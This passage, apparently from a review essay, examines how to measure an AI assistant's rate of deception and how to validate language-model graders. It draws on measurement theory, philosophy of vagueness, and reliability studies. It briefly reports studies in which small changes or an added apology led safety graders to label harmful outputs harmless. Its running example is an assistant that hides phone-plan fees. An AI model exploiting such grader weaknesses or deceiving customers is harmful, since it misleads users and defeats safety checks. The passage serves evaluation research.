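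The team still can't choose just any meaning, because the range of meanings that people attach to "deception" is fairly stable at any one time. Within that range, Adcock and Collier advise researchers to justify their choice by the purpose of the study and to avoid claiming that it is the only meaning the word allows. They also want more than a one-sentence definition. A full account would list the parts of deception and explain how it differs from related things such as honest error and tact. Some vagueness would remain even then, because the definition in the table relies on a "reasonable user" and people will disagree about who that is.

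### How the argument reached AI evaluation

Jacobs and Wallach brought measurement theory into computer science through the dispute over fairness. They divided construct validity into seven kinds, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable* later used to examine language-model graders. Each kind raises a question that a team could ask about a deception grader:

| Kind of validity | Question about the grader |
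|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible to someone who reads the transcripts? |
| Content | Does the rubric cover every form of deception in the definition? |
| Convergent | Do the labels agree with other measures of deception? |
| Discriminant | Do the labels vary with something else, such as politeness? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related outcomes, such as customer complaints? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers already know about deception? |
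| Consequential | What happens when people start to use the rate? |

*Neither Valid nor Reliable*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that researchers adopted language-model graders before anyone had checked them properly. It identifies four assumptions behind their use, the first of which is that a language model can stand in for human judges. Early studies defended this assumption with convergent validity, by showing that a model's scores correlated with human scores. That evidence depends on the quality of the human scores, and the paper cites a survey of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and missing or inconsistent definitions.

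SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings, shows how this happens. The original raters judged fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, on a scale from 1 to 5, while viewing five summaries at once. The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable* compared the instructions in three later papers that used the collection to test language models. One wrote its own definition, which added spelling and word choice, and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which the position paper describes as the name of a speech disorder. The third gave no definition. All three reported on "fluency", so they shared a background concept, but not a systematized concept, with the people whose ratings they used as the standard.

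The second assumption is that language models are capable evaluators. The paper cites evidence against this, including the departures from the rubric that Feuer and colleagues measured. Models can also explain their scores in fluent prose, which gives the scores high face validity even when they are wrong.

The third assumption is that graders make it possible to evaluate far more outputs, particularly for safety. In one study that the paper cites, small changes to harmful outputs led safety graders to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could have the same effect. An apology doesn't make a request safer, so these graders have poor discriminant validity, because their verdicts depend partly on style. Developers also use language models to train the systems that similar models later grade, which can raise scores without improving safety.

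The fourth assumption is that graders are cheap. The paper accepts that they usually cost less than human raters, but it holds that a full validity argument should include consequences such as energy use, lost work for annotators and possible discrimination.

The paper bases these points on a selective reading of well-known studies, so it can show that the problems occur but not how often. For a broader review, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how designers chose what to measure, which tasks to use and how to score them, and concluded that these weaknesses undermine the claims made from the results. They also recommended defining the measured property.

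### Measuring temperature before defining it

A strict rule that a property must be defined before it is measured would have ruled out early thermometers. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People began with the vague idea that some things feel hotter than others. They then noticed that a column of mercury expands when things feel hotter, that observers agree better about the mercury than about the feeling, and that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Eventually kinetic theory explained why the mercury expands. By then, scientists trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first used to check it.

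The philosopher Hasok Chang traces this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) and shows scientists improving the instruments and the concept together, using each to refine the other. At one stage they faced a problem much like that of graders A and B. Mercury and alcohol thermometers, marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, gave different readings in between, and nobody had a true temperature to check them against.

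In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault could therefore reject some instruments before anyone had a satisfactory theory of temperature.

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably argue that a team should start with a rough rubric, look at the cases where graders disagree, and improve the rubric and the definition together. The better versions of the validity-first view allow this. Adcock and Collier let researchers revise a concept in light of the scores, and Cronbach and Meehl thought that psychologists would know exactly what anxiety is only once they knew all the laws that involve it. But the view does rule out publishing the first rough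 score as the rate of deception.

The harder issue is whether language-model graders have the advantages that made progress possible for thermometers. One advantage was that the instruments worked in different ways. A hand and a mercury thermometer err for unrelated reasons, so when they agree, the most likely explanation is that both respond to heat. Language-model graders have learned from similar text. The votes of Kohli's nine models together carried only about as much information as two independent votes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between a hand and a thermometer.

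More independent measures of deception exist. A team could ask users after the conversation what they think the phone plan costs, compare the assistant's statements with the product documents, or edit transcripts to add or remove a lie and see whether the grade changes. These methods can also fail, but mostly for different reasons than a grader that misreads a transcript.

Scientists studying heat also had stable laws. Ice melts at the same temperature in every laboratory, so anyone can check a thermometer against it years later. Nobody has found a similar regularity for deception, and an assistant's habits can change with each round of training. A team can keep a fixed set of transcripts and use the outright lies and the innocent conversations as reference points, but graders A and B already agree on those cases. Their 12-point gap comes entirely from the cases in between.

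Intelligence testing is probably a closer comparison than temperature. Cronbach and Meehl present it as another success, because psychologists first checked the tests against teachers' opinions and later came to trust the tests more than the opinions. But the tests improved for decades without producing an agreed concept of intelligence. Borsboom mentions a study in which theorists asked to define it each gave a slightly different answer.

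Researchers studying temperature eventually found one quantity that explained the readings. Researchers studying deception might find that misleading impressions predict customers' losses far better than false statements do. A consumer agency would then have good reason to adopt the broader definition, but a court deciding whether a company made false statements would still need the narrower one. Even if each validated a perfect grader against its own definition, the agency would report 30% for the 1,000 transcripts and the court would report 10%.

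## The view that some properties have no single true rate

The consumer agency and the court would disagree only about the 200 borderline transcripts. On the fifth view, the meaning of "deceptive" determines the correct label for the other 800, but neither "yes" nor "no" is uniquely correct for these 200, so the transcripts have no single true rate of deception. A careful team can report that the rate lies between 10% and 30%, or report one figure together with the definition or threshold used to get it.

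The width of the range equals the share of items that are borderline. If only 5 of the 1,000 transcripts were borderline, the range would run from 10% to 10.5%, and reporting a single figure would do no harm. Metrologists accept that a person's height has a set of true values, but those values are very close together. For deception, the range may be wider than the differences between the systems that a benchmark compares.

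Only some figures inside the range are reasonable answers. Of the 200 borderline transcripts, 150 hide a cost, so a definition that covers only lies and hidden costs gives 25%. Grader A's 16% is also inside the range, but it reflects how A tends to grade doubtful cases as well as the assistant's behaviour.

### Cases that no inquiry can settle

Some cases are borderline only because of the method used to settle them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a mother can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index. If the result is unclear, she can consult a more detailed chart. Other cases are borderline whatever method people use, such as whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him.

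A transcript can be borderline because graders lack evidence or because the property is ill-defined. Suppose the assistant says that a plan has no cancellation fee, and graders disagree about whether this is deceptive because they haven't seen the contract. Reading the contract would settle the matter. In the phone-plan transcript, however, people can know the price, the fee, what the assistant left out and what the customer ended up believing, and still disagree. A team should therefore look for missing evidence before it declares a rate indeterminate.

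People also give unstable answers about borderline cases. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, cites a 1978 study in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle and answered inconsistently themselves. A grader whose label changes between runs may have been given a similar case, or it may have missed a sentence. Égré adds that in 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel considered questions about whether a word like "heap" applies "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

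A team could end the uncertainty by adopting a precise definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this changes the topic and keeps only the name. A speaker can say which meaning of an ambiguous word they intended, but they can't make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it, because the ordinary word has no such precise meaning. Similarly, a benchmark that defines deception as making a false statement has an exact rate, but for a more precise property with the same name.

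Some precise definitions are still better than others. The encyclopedia suggests judging them by how simple and fruitful they are and how much ordinary usage they preserve. A definition that counted outright lies as honest would conflict badly with ordinary usage, so not every rate between 0% and 100% is defensible under this view.

### Hidden boundaries and missing truth values

Suppose the assistant fails to mention a fee of one cent. Hardly anyone would call this deceptive. If leaving out a fee of a certain size isn't deceptive, then leaving out a fee one cent larger surely isn't either. But repeating that step 20,000 times implies that leaving out a fee of about $200 isn't deceptive either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. The main theories of vagueness try to explain what is wrong with the argument, and they have different implications for a "true rate".

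Epistemicists think that hiding a fee becomes deceptive at some exact cent, but that nobody can know which. The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance with a margin for error. To know that hiding a $20 fee is deceptive, a person needs to be right by more than luck, so hiding a $19.99 fee must be deceptive too. A person therefore can't know the answer for a fee right next to the boundary, because an almost identical fee has the opposite answer.

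If epistemicism is correct, the transcripts have one true rate, perhaps 10%, 25% or 30%, but this doesn't help a team find it. A grader's expected score might equal the true rate by luck, but no set of reference labels could show that it did, because the people who wrote the labels can't know where the boundary lies either.

Critics find the hidden boundary hard to believe. The philosopher Hartry Field argues that a rational person can't fear having just crossed the threshold into old age, which suggests that people who understand the word "old" already know that no such threshold exists. An epistemicist can reply that someone who bets against every possible threshold, one at a time, must lose one of the bets if people do become old at some point.

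Supervaluationists deny that borderline statements are true or false. On their theory, a statement is true if it is true under every admissible way of making its vague words precise, and false if it is false under all of them. Otherwise it has no truth value. If the three definitions mentioned so far are the only admissible ones for the transcripts, they give these results:

| Statement | Only lies count (10%) | Lies and hidden costs count (25%) | All misleading impressions count (30%) | Verdict |
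|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% are deceptive | True | True | True | True |
| At most 30% are deceptive | True | True | True | True |
| Exactly 10% are deceptive | True | False | False | No truth value |
| Exactly 16% are deceptive | False | False | False | False |
| Some exact percentage is deceptive | True | True | True | True |

On this view, Grader A's figure of 16% is worse than the court's 10%. The 16% figure lies inside the range, but no admissible definition gives it, so it is false as a rate of deception.

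The last row is awkward for supervaluationists. They have to accept that some exact percentage of the transcripts is deceptive, while rejecting each particular percentage as the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry about when childhood ends. A supervaluationist will officially assert that someone was a child on one day and not on the next, then add that there isn't really a sharp threshold. Supervaluationism therefore supports the claim that no particular number is the settled rate of deception, but not the claim that the transcripts have no rate at all.

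Subvaluationists count a statement as true if at least one precise definition makes it true, and false if at least one makes it false. "Exactly 10% are deceptive" and "exactly 30% are deceptive" would then each be both true and false. Other philosophers use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If every borderline transcript were deceptive to degree 0.5, the average would be 20%. Critics such as the philosopher Mark Sainsbury object that an exact degree is as arbitrary as an exact boundary.

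A team can publish the range without deciding between epistemicism and supervaluationism, but the choice matters if the team wants to average the rates. An epistemicist who thinks that 10% and 30% are equally likely to be the hidden true rate can give 20% as the expected value, just as for any other unknown fact. A supervaluationist thinks there is no hidden true rate, and so would regard 20% as an average of answers to two different questions.

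All of these theories face the problem that "borderline" is also vague. A larger collection would probably contain conversations in which the assistant praised a product slightly too warmly, and people could disagree about whether those are borderline or clearly innocent. The ends of the range are therefore less exact than "10% to 30%" suggests. A team can let others check the ends by stating the narrowest and broadest definitions it considered, though someone still has to decide which definitions to allow.

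### Asking for every reasonable label

Most benchmarks use forced choice, in which a rater must pick exactly one label for each item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose letting raters mark every label they find reasonable. For a yes/no property, a rater then returns one of three response sets: "yes", "no", or both.

The team next calculates, for each item, the share of raters whose response set includes "yes". It chooses a threshold and counts an item as having the property if that share reaches it. The rate is the share of items counted as having the property.

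Suppose that for each of the 200 borderline transcripts, 20% of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 40% find both labels reasonable, and 40% find only "no" reasonable. "Yes" is then reasonable to 60% of raters. All raters accept only "yes" for the outright lies and only "no" for the innocent conversations. With a threshold of 0.5, the borderline transcripts count as deceptive and the rate is 30%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 excludes them and lowers the rate to 10%.

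The rate drops abruptly from 30% to 10% because the example treats all borderline transcripts alike. If the share of raters who found "yes" reasonable instead ranged evenly from 20% to 100% across those transcripts, the rate would be 22.5% at a threshold of 0.5 and 17.5% at 0.7. A chart of the rate at every threshold would show readers how much the rate depends on the threshold chosen.

More ratings help with this method, as long as they come from new raters. Suppose the team asks only five people about each transcript. If 60% of the whole pool would find "yes" reasonable for each borderline transcript, at least three of the five will agree for about 68% of those transcripts, and at least four will for about 34%. The team would then report about 24% at the lower threshold and 17% at the higher one. With more raters per transcript, these figures would approach 30% and 10%.

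### What forced choices hide

Many teams already have large collections of forced-choice labels and would like to work out the response sets from them. This is generally impossible. Let *a* be the share of raters who find only "yes" reasonable, *c* the share who find both labels reasonable, and *f* the fraction of that second group who answer "yes" when they have to choose. The share of "yes" answers is

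*a* + *f* × *c*

The team observes only this total. In the example of the voting rules, 40% of a large pool of labellers would call any given borderline transcript deceptive. At least three different situations could produce that figure:

| Only "yes" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Of these, say "yes" if forced | Forced-choice "yes" | "Yes" is reasonable | Rate at threshold 0.5 | Rate at threshold 0.7 |
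|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | none to ask | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

A million more forced choices would make the 40% more precise but wouldn't show which row is right. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, under their model of how raters choose, forced-choice data determine how common each response set is only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has a separate answer for every possible response set. Otherwise, infinitely many mixtures of response sets fit the same data.

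A yes/no task becomes fully specified if the team adds a "maybe" option and tells raters to choose it exactly when both labels are reasonable. This is impractical on a five-point scale, which would need a separate option for each of the 31 combinations of points a rater could find reasonable. When a team can't fully specify the task, Guerdan and colleagues recommend directly collecting response sets, which are all the options a rater finds reasonable.

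A team with old forced-choice labels can also take a small sample of transcripts and ask people both which answer they choose and which answers they find reasonable. Suppose a third of the people who choose "no" on a borderline transcript also find "yes" reasonable. If 40% chose "yes" and 60% chose "no", the team adds a third of the 60% to the 40% and estimates that 60% find "yes" reasonable. The same correction works for the rest of the collection only if people resolve doubtful cases there as they do in the sample.

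### Choosing the wrong grader

Forced choice can also mislead a team that is choosing a grader. Suppose graders A and B would both mark both labels as reasonable for every borderline transcript. The 12-point gap between their rates would then come entirely from how often each answers "yes" on those transcripts when it has to choose (30% for A and 90% for B). Asking each grader for a response set, which includes every label it considers reasonable, would remove the gap.

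A team that compares the graders with the labellers' majority vote won't notice this. Because 40% of labellers say "yes", the majority label for a borderline transcript is "no". A agrees with that label 70% of the time and B 10% of the time, so the team chooses A. But if the team wants to catch every transcript that at least half of people could reasonably call deceptive, B is the better choice, because it flags three times as many of them.

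Guerdan and colleagues tested for this problem on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Graders chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen by comparing response sets. That comparison averages, across items and labels, the squared difference between the share of people who find a label reasonable and the corresponding share for the grader.

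The tasks covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues judged each choice of grader by how well it filtered out unwanted outputs and estimated how common a property is. In the preprint, each of eight models answered ten times per item in both formats. The models differed greatly in how they resolved doubtful cases. In one task on the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a model that chose the negative label also found the positive one reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. On the same task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

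These results depend on a simulation. The existing datasets contained people's forced choices but not their response sets, so the researchers assumed that people resolve doubtful cases in ways that vary within the range found for the models. They also assumed that this tendency is the same for every item in a task. The experiments show that the usual method can choose badly under plausible conditions, with 31% as the worst result, but they can't show how often this happens with real raters or current models.

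A response set also doesn't show why a rater marked both labels. The rater may think that a competent speaker could correctly use either one, or that only one is correct without knowing which. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, defend the idea of faultless disagreement in borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who learn a case is borderline lose confidence in their verdict, while people who learn that "judgment" has a second correct spelling don't. An epistemicist would therefore treat "both" as an admission of ignorance. A team can at least distinguish missing facts from vague words by adding an "I need more information" option.

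### Disagreement as information

Researchers who use human labels usually assume that raters who disagree with the majority are mistaken. Perspectivists, including a growing number of researchers in language processing, reject this assumption. According to Guerdan and colleagues, perspectivists treat disagreement as a signal to preserve in training and evaluation instead of noise to remove.

The argument is strongest when disagreement follows a pattern. Égré cites evidence that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old apply "old" differently, and that people's own height influences whom they call tall. Random mistakes would not produce such patterns, so averaging the judgments removes information about how different groups use the word.

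Suppose half the raters of the phone-plan transcript have once paid an unexpected cancellation fee and half haven't. Of those who have, 90% find "yes" a reasonable answer, compared with 30% of the rest. The average is 60%, which describes neither group. If the other borderline transcripts divide people the same way, a threshold of 0.5 gives a rate of 30% for raters who have paid a fee and 10% for those who haven't. A company could change its reported rate by changing whom it recruits, without altering any labels, and a majority vote would hide this.

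The same 60% could come from a population in which 60% of people accept only "yes" and 40% accept only "no". Those people would disagree with each other, while many raters in the earlier example were individually undecided. A team can tell the two situations apart by also reporting the share who find "no" reasonable, which is 40% in the divided population and 80% in the undecided one.

Perspectivism allows a team to treat some labels as mistakes. A rater who overlooked an outright lie has made a mistake, and most would say so once someone pointed out the sentence. The team can therefore show raters the relevant facts, ask again, and treat the disagreement that remains as a difference in standards. This test isn't perfect, since raters may give in to pressure, but it prevents ordinary errors from widening the range.

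The approach also leaves open whose perspectives matter. A panel of the company's sales staff might find it normal to omit the fee. Their disagreement with customers is worth knowing, but it is a poor reason to lower the rate in a benchmark meant to protect customers.

### A ranking that reverses

Many readers care less about a system's exact rate than about which of two systems is better. Borderline items can change that comparison too. Suppose system X is the assistant in the 1,000 transcripts, with 10% clear cases of deception and 20% borderline ones, and system Y has 14% clear cases and 5% borderline ones.

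| Treatment of borderline items | Rate for X | Rate for Y | Less deceptive system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None count (strict definition) | 10% | 14% | X |
| 30% count, as with grader A | 16% | 15.5% | Y, barely |
| 90% count, as with grader B | 28% | 18.5% | Y |
| All count (inclusive definition) | 30% | 19% | Y |

If a fraction *w* of the borderline items counts, X's rate is 10 + 20*w* and Y's is 14 + 5*w*. The rates are equal when *w* is 4/15, or about 27%. X looks more honest below that point, and Y looks more honest above it.

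Statistical tests wouldn't detect the reversal. With 1,000 randomly sampled conversations per system, X's 4-point advantage under the strict definition and Y's 11-point advantage under the inclusive one would both be statistically significant. Two teams using different definitions could therefore publish opposite rankings without either making an error.

Two systems can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose system Z has 12% clear cases and 25% borderline ones, so its range of 12% to 37% overlaps with X's range of 10% to 30%. Comparing Z's lowest figure with X's highest would be a mistake, because it applies a strict definition to one system and an inclusive one to the other. If the team uses the same definition for both, Z is worse whether that definition is strict (12% against 10%) or inclusive (37% against 30%).

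Checking only the two extreme definitions can miss a reversal. If all of Z's borderline conversations involve false urgency, then under the definition that covers lies and hidden costs, Z's rate is 12% and X's is 25%. The team can call X less deceptive without qualification only if X has the lower rate under every admissible definition. Here, it would have to say that the ranking depends on how much false urgency matters.

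### Decisions that need one number

Critics of this view can fairly object that a benchmark exists to provide an answer, and that a range of 10% to 30% doesn't give one to a regulator who has to approve or reject a product, or to a company that has to choose between two systems.

The range is sometimes enough to decide whether the assistant passes. If the regulator allows a rate of up to 35%, the assistant passes under every admissible definition, and if the limit is 5%, it fails under all of them. If the limit is 20%, the result depends on whether the borderline transcripts count. More grading can't resolve this, so the regulator has to consider what the limit is for. If it exists to protect customers from unexpected costs, hidden fees should count.

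Guerdan and colleagues similarly leave the threshold to whoever will use the labels. A content moderator may remove anything toxic under one reasonable interpretation, even if the raters would have decided it was not toxic. Someone deciding whether to punish a company may want nearly everyone to agree before counting a conversation as deceptive. Égré makes the same point about automatic classifiers, whose threshold depends partly on the drawbacks and benefits of each decision.

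The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued that vague words in general depend on people's interests. Dandelions are weeds to someone who looks after a lawn but not to a farmer who grows them for food or wine. On her account, the agency and the court could both correctly apply "deceptive" to different sets of transcripts, because their interests differ.

A decision can require a single number even when no single number is true. Many laws treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday because courts and schools need a definite rule. That age is a convention, so a country that chose nineteen wouldn't be wrong about when childhood ends.

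Developers could abuse the freedom to choose a threshold. Once the results are in, X's developer has a reason to prefer the strict definition and Y's developer the inclusive one. Benchmark designers can prevent this by fixing the threshold before anyone grades the systems. They can also publish the clear and borderline shares separately, with the borderline cases broken down by type. The court could then use the 10% for X, the agency could add the other 20%, and a buyer who cares only about hidden costs could work out the 25%.

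## What reliability and agreement figures show about a grader

Benchmark designers usually defend a grader by showing that it repeats its verdicts when it regrades items, or that its verdicts match people's. The five views differ on how much this proves. A grader mostly needs to be consistent if repetition gives the true rate, but it only needs to agree with people if human labels are the standard. On the validity-first view, neither is sufficient. If some items have no single correct label, perfect agreement on them may only mean that everyone made the same arbitrary choice.

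### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people label 100 transcripts, and each calls 10 of them deceptive. They agree on 88 transcripts, but mostly because there are 84 that neither calls deceptive. They agree on only 4 deceptive ones, and each flags 6 that the other doesn't.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If each person said "yes" to a random 10% of the transcripts, both would say "yes" to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both would say "no" to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is

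(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A grader that answered "no" every time would agree with either person on 90% of the transcripts, which is more than the two people agree with each other, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of items in each category. If a grader correctly labels 90% of deceptive transcripts and 90% of innocent ones, its kappa with the correct labels is 0.80 when half the transcripts are deceptive, but 0.59 when only a tenth are.

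In one pass over the 1,000 transcripts, graders A and B from the constructed example agree on all 800 clear cases and on about 68 of the 200 borderline ones. Their overall agreement is 86.8% and their kappa is 0.62, which counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale. On the borderline transcripts alone, they agree 34% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is zero. All of their agreement beyond chance comes from the clear cases. Adding 400 more outright lies would raise the overall kappa to 0.81 without changing how either grader treats a borderline case.

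### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 graders from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The graders compared pairs of answers on three benchmarks. The labels in MT-Bench record which answer people preferred, those in JudgeBench record which answer is correct, and those in RewardBench record which answer the designers chose as the better one. These are results for six of the graders:

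| Grader | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench | Verdict changes when answers swap places, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.977 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.954 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.932 | 11.4% |
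| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.988 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.992 | 18.9% |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every grader. Norman and colleagues attribute this drop to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer or tie). If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out ties, so it probably covers easier comparisons than kappa does. On RewardBench, where every pair has one preferred answer, the average drop was only about 10 points, close to what chance correction alone would produce.

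The ranking of the graders also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. Part of the movement occurs because the graders' kappas on MT-Bench all lie within 14 points of each other, so small differences change the order. On JudgeBench they spread over 60 points. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench but between 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. A team that validated them only against people's preferences would have missed a large improvement in how well they recognised correct answers.

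Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the graders that took repeated tests, but it was also among the most biased by position. Across both orders of each pair, it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased grader would do so 50% of the time. Its JudgeBench kappa was the third lowest. Repeated gradings share the error from position bias, so the high consistency partly reflects that bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro combined a reliability of 0.977 with very little position bias, so high consistency isn't in itself a bad sign.

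Many graders were more sensitive to answer order on harder questions. When the answers swapped places, seven of 16 graders changed their verdict at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench as on the easier MT-Bench. The two strongest graders changed theirs less often on JudgeBench. All of these figures come from runs at temperature zero with step-by-step reasoning off or minimal, so they may not describe the same models in ordinary use.

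### A reliability figure that describes the answers

Exam boards can estimate reliability from a single sitting. If pupils who get one question right also tend to get the others right, the questions seem to measure something in common, and the total mark is probably repeatable. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, measures this consistency for questions marked right or wrong. A team whose grader checks each answer against a list of criteria can calculate it from existing verdicts, without repeating the grading or collecting human labels.

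The Spearman–Brown formula gives roughly KR-20 when it is applied to criteria instead of repeated grades, with the average correlation between criteria replacing the reliability of one grade.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tests whether KR-20 measures the grader. Its 210 short answers to science questions were assembled from separate claims, so the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was certain without human labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and produced usable verdicts for 180. Of its verdicts on individual criteria, 4.7% were wrong, nearly always because it credited an answer with a claim it didn't contain. KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones.

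A perfect grader would have scored almost the same as Haiku on the first figure, so the low coefficient does not show that Haiku is unreliable. The coefficient is low because each answer contains a random selection of claims, so the presence of one claim does little to predict the presence of the others. The average correlation between criteria was 0.098, and with ten criteria the formula gives a coefficient of 0.52.

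The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence. Haiku's errors clustered on particular questions, which raised the coefficient. The same number of errors scattered independently would have lowered it to about 0.47. With so few questions, the data also can't exclude a difference of 0.05 between Haiku and a perfect grader.

In the paper's simulations, changing only how much the answers varied in completeness moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, with the error rate fixed at 4.7%. A grader with a 20% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457, slightly higher than the 0.451 for a grader with a 10% error rate on a less varied set of answers.

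The dependability index, a statistic for pass/fail decisions, has a similar problem. With a pass mark of six criteria out of ten, Haiku made the correct decision for 90% of the answers, but its index was only 0.52. A grader that made no mistakes would have had an index of 0.54. The index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how far they would lie without measurement error, so it is not the probability of a correct decision, even though both run from 0 to 1.

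The paper recommends that teams with correct labels report each coefficient beside the same coefficient computed on those labels. It also concludes that a claim about the grader itself requires either correct labels or an experiment that varies something about the grading, such as the wording of the instructions. KR-20 can still measure whether the criteria tend to rank the answers in the same order.

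### Changing the wording of the prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do vary the wording. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, every output *j* has a hidden quality *θ*ⱼ, and every version *p* of the grading prompt has its own strictness. The probability that the grader gives the output a score of at least *k* is

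1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ₚ(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ₚₖ)))

The threshold *b*ₚₖ is the quality at which a score of *k* or more has a 50% probability, and *a*ₚ sets how sharply that probability rises with quality around the threshold. A stricter prompt has higher thresholds, but the output's quality is the same under every prompt.

The researchers made three small changes to each prompt, adding typos or line breaks or replacing a few words with synonyms. They then applied two checks. The first, prompt consistency, requires outputs with the same score to vary in estimated quality by about the same amount under each version of the prompt. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that remains after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. The method compares a grader with people only if the grader passes both checks.

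Running both checks is better than reporting only a correlation with human scores, because it can show whether a low correlation comes from an unstable grader or a stable one with a different standard. It also tests whether scores change with the prompt's wording, which repeating a fixed prompt can't do. None of the seven models passed both checks on every criterion. More detailed instructions generally made the scores less sensitive to wording, so a team can try adding detail if its scores vary this way.

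Marginal reliability falls when the outputs have similar quality, however good the grader is. *Three Ways* therefore objects to how Choi and colleagues interpret the second check, where they treat a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Some of their results support this objection. All seven models had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when they judged whether chatbot replies were understandable. The models could grade other criteria well, so they could probably recognise an understandable reply too. Their reliability was more likely low because most replies were understandable, which left little variation to measure. GPT-4o's reliability on naturalness rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the scale went from three points to five. The model and the conversations were the same, so the lower figure can't have shown a fundamental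 limit of the model.

High reliability can also be misleading. When the models rated generated and edited images, their marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, yet their scores barely correlated with people's scores for the same images. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models and the people were judging different aspects of quality. Here the problem did show up in the prompt-consistency check, which every model failed on every image task.

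A grader could also pass both checks while measuring the wrong thing, such as length, because the method estimates *θ* from the grader's own scores.

### Edits that should change the verdict

Swapping two answers is one of many changes that shouldn't affect which answer wins. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add the opposite requirement, that an edit that changes the property should change the verdict. They measure both:

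- Invariance is the share of property-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity is the share of property-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

A grader is invariant if its verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the property unchanged, and sensitive if its verdict changes when an edit changes the property. Neither figure is informative alone, because a grader that always says "no" has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. Measuring both comes close to testing Borsboom's account of validity, which requires differences in the property to cause differences in the score.

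The property in this study was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve flood forecasts in one river basin. Changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" widens the scope of the claim, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. Changing the layout or formality of the sentence should make no difference.

The study had people decide which edits changed the property, because using a language model would have meant testing one model against another. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the graders came from a third group of families. Three people, who didn't know which sentence was the original, decided whether the new sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. They agreed on 85% of their paired judgments. Of the 288 edits meant to change the property, 246 passed this process, as did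 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

Each of the seven graders gave a score, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each one that kept its invariance at 0.90 or above. They found the following average rates of changed verdicts:

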